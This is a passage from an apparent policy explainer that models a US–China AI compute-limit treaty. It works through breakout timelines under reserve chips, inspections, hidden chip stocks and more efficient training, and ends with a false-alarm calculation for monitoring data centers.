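- **Reserve:** Each may keep up to 500,000 chips that it can switch from ordinary work to a large training run within 30 days.
- **Suspicion:** A country that receives a query must reply within five days and admit inspectors within 20. If they find a breach, or it refuses them, the other country may restart.
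- **Exit:** A country may leave with 120 days' notice.

Suppose that a training run of three times the limit would give a country an important advantage, and that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day. A year after signing, China secretly starts such a run on 100,000 undeclared chips. It will take

3 × 10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 347 days

On day 60, American analysts notice that a data center is using more electricity than its declared work requires. Washington sends a query, waits the full 20 days, and spends 30 more switching its reserve. A matching run on 500,000 chips takes 69 days, so the United States finishes on day 179, well ahead of China. If Beijing can foresee this, it has little reason to cheat.

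Different assumptions change the result:

| Situation | China finishes | United States finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | Day 347 | Day 179 |
| American restart takes 180 days instead of 30 | Day 347 | Day 329 |
| China hides 300,000 chips | Day 116 | Day 179 |
| Training becomes four times as efficient | Day 87 | Day 127 |

A slow decline in readiness uses up nearly all of the American margin, even though nobody has broken a budgeted commitment. A larger hidden stock of chips would defeat the agreement, because even if analysts noticed the run on its first day, the United States would finish on day 119, three days late. That stock would also be enough to complete a run within the 120-day notice period, so inspectors would have to stay until the last day of that period.

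More efficient training creates two problems. First, the dangerous run now needs only 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is below the limit and therefore legal. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Second, even if the two countries had lowered the limit in time to make the run a breach, the United States would still lose the race, because both training runs would be shorter while noticing the breach, sending inspectors and switching chips would take as long as before.

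If the United States restarts, however quickly, both countries end up with the kind of model that the limit was supposed to prevent. The reserve protects the American position, but it protects against dangerous AI only if it deters China from cheating.

The analysts might also be wrong. Suppose that 1 in 20 data centers hides a forbidden run, and that monitoring flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 data centers, it would flag 45 with hidden runs and 95 without, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. Inspectors could clear up most of the false alarms, but Beijing might keep them out to protect commercial or military secrets, much as Khrushchev did.

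In the original case, Washington would have 168 days to spare. It could switch its chips without starting the run, tell Beijing exactly what it had done, and press for a narrower inspection that measured only computing and power use. If China might have hidden 300,000 chips, Washington would have no time to spare. It would have to either risk falling behind or start a dangerous training run because of an alarm that was probably false.
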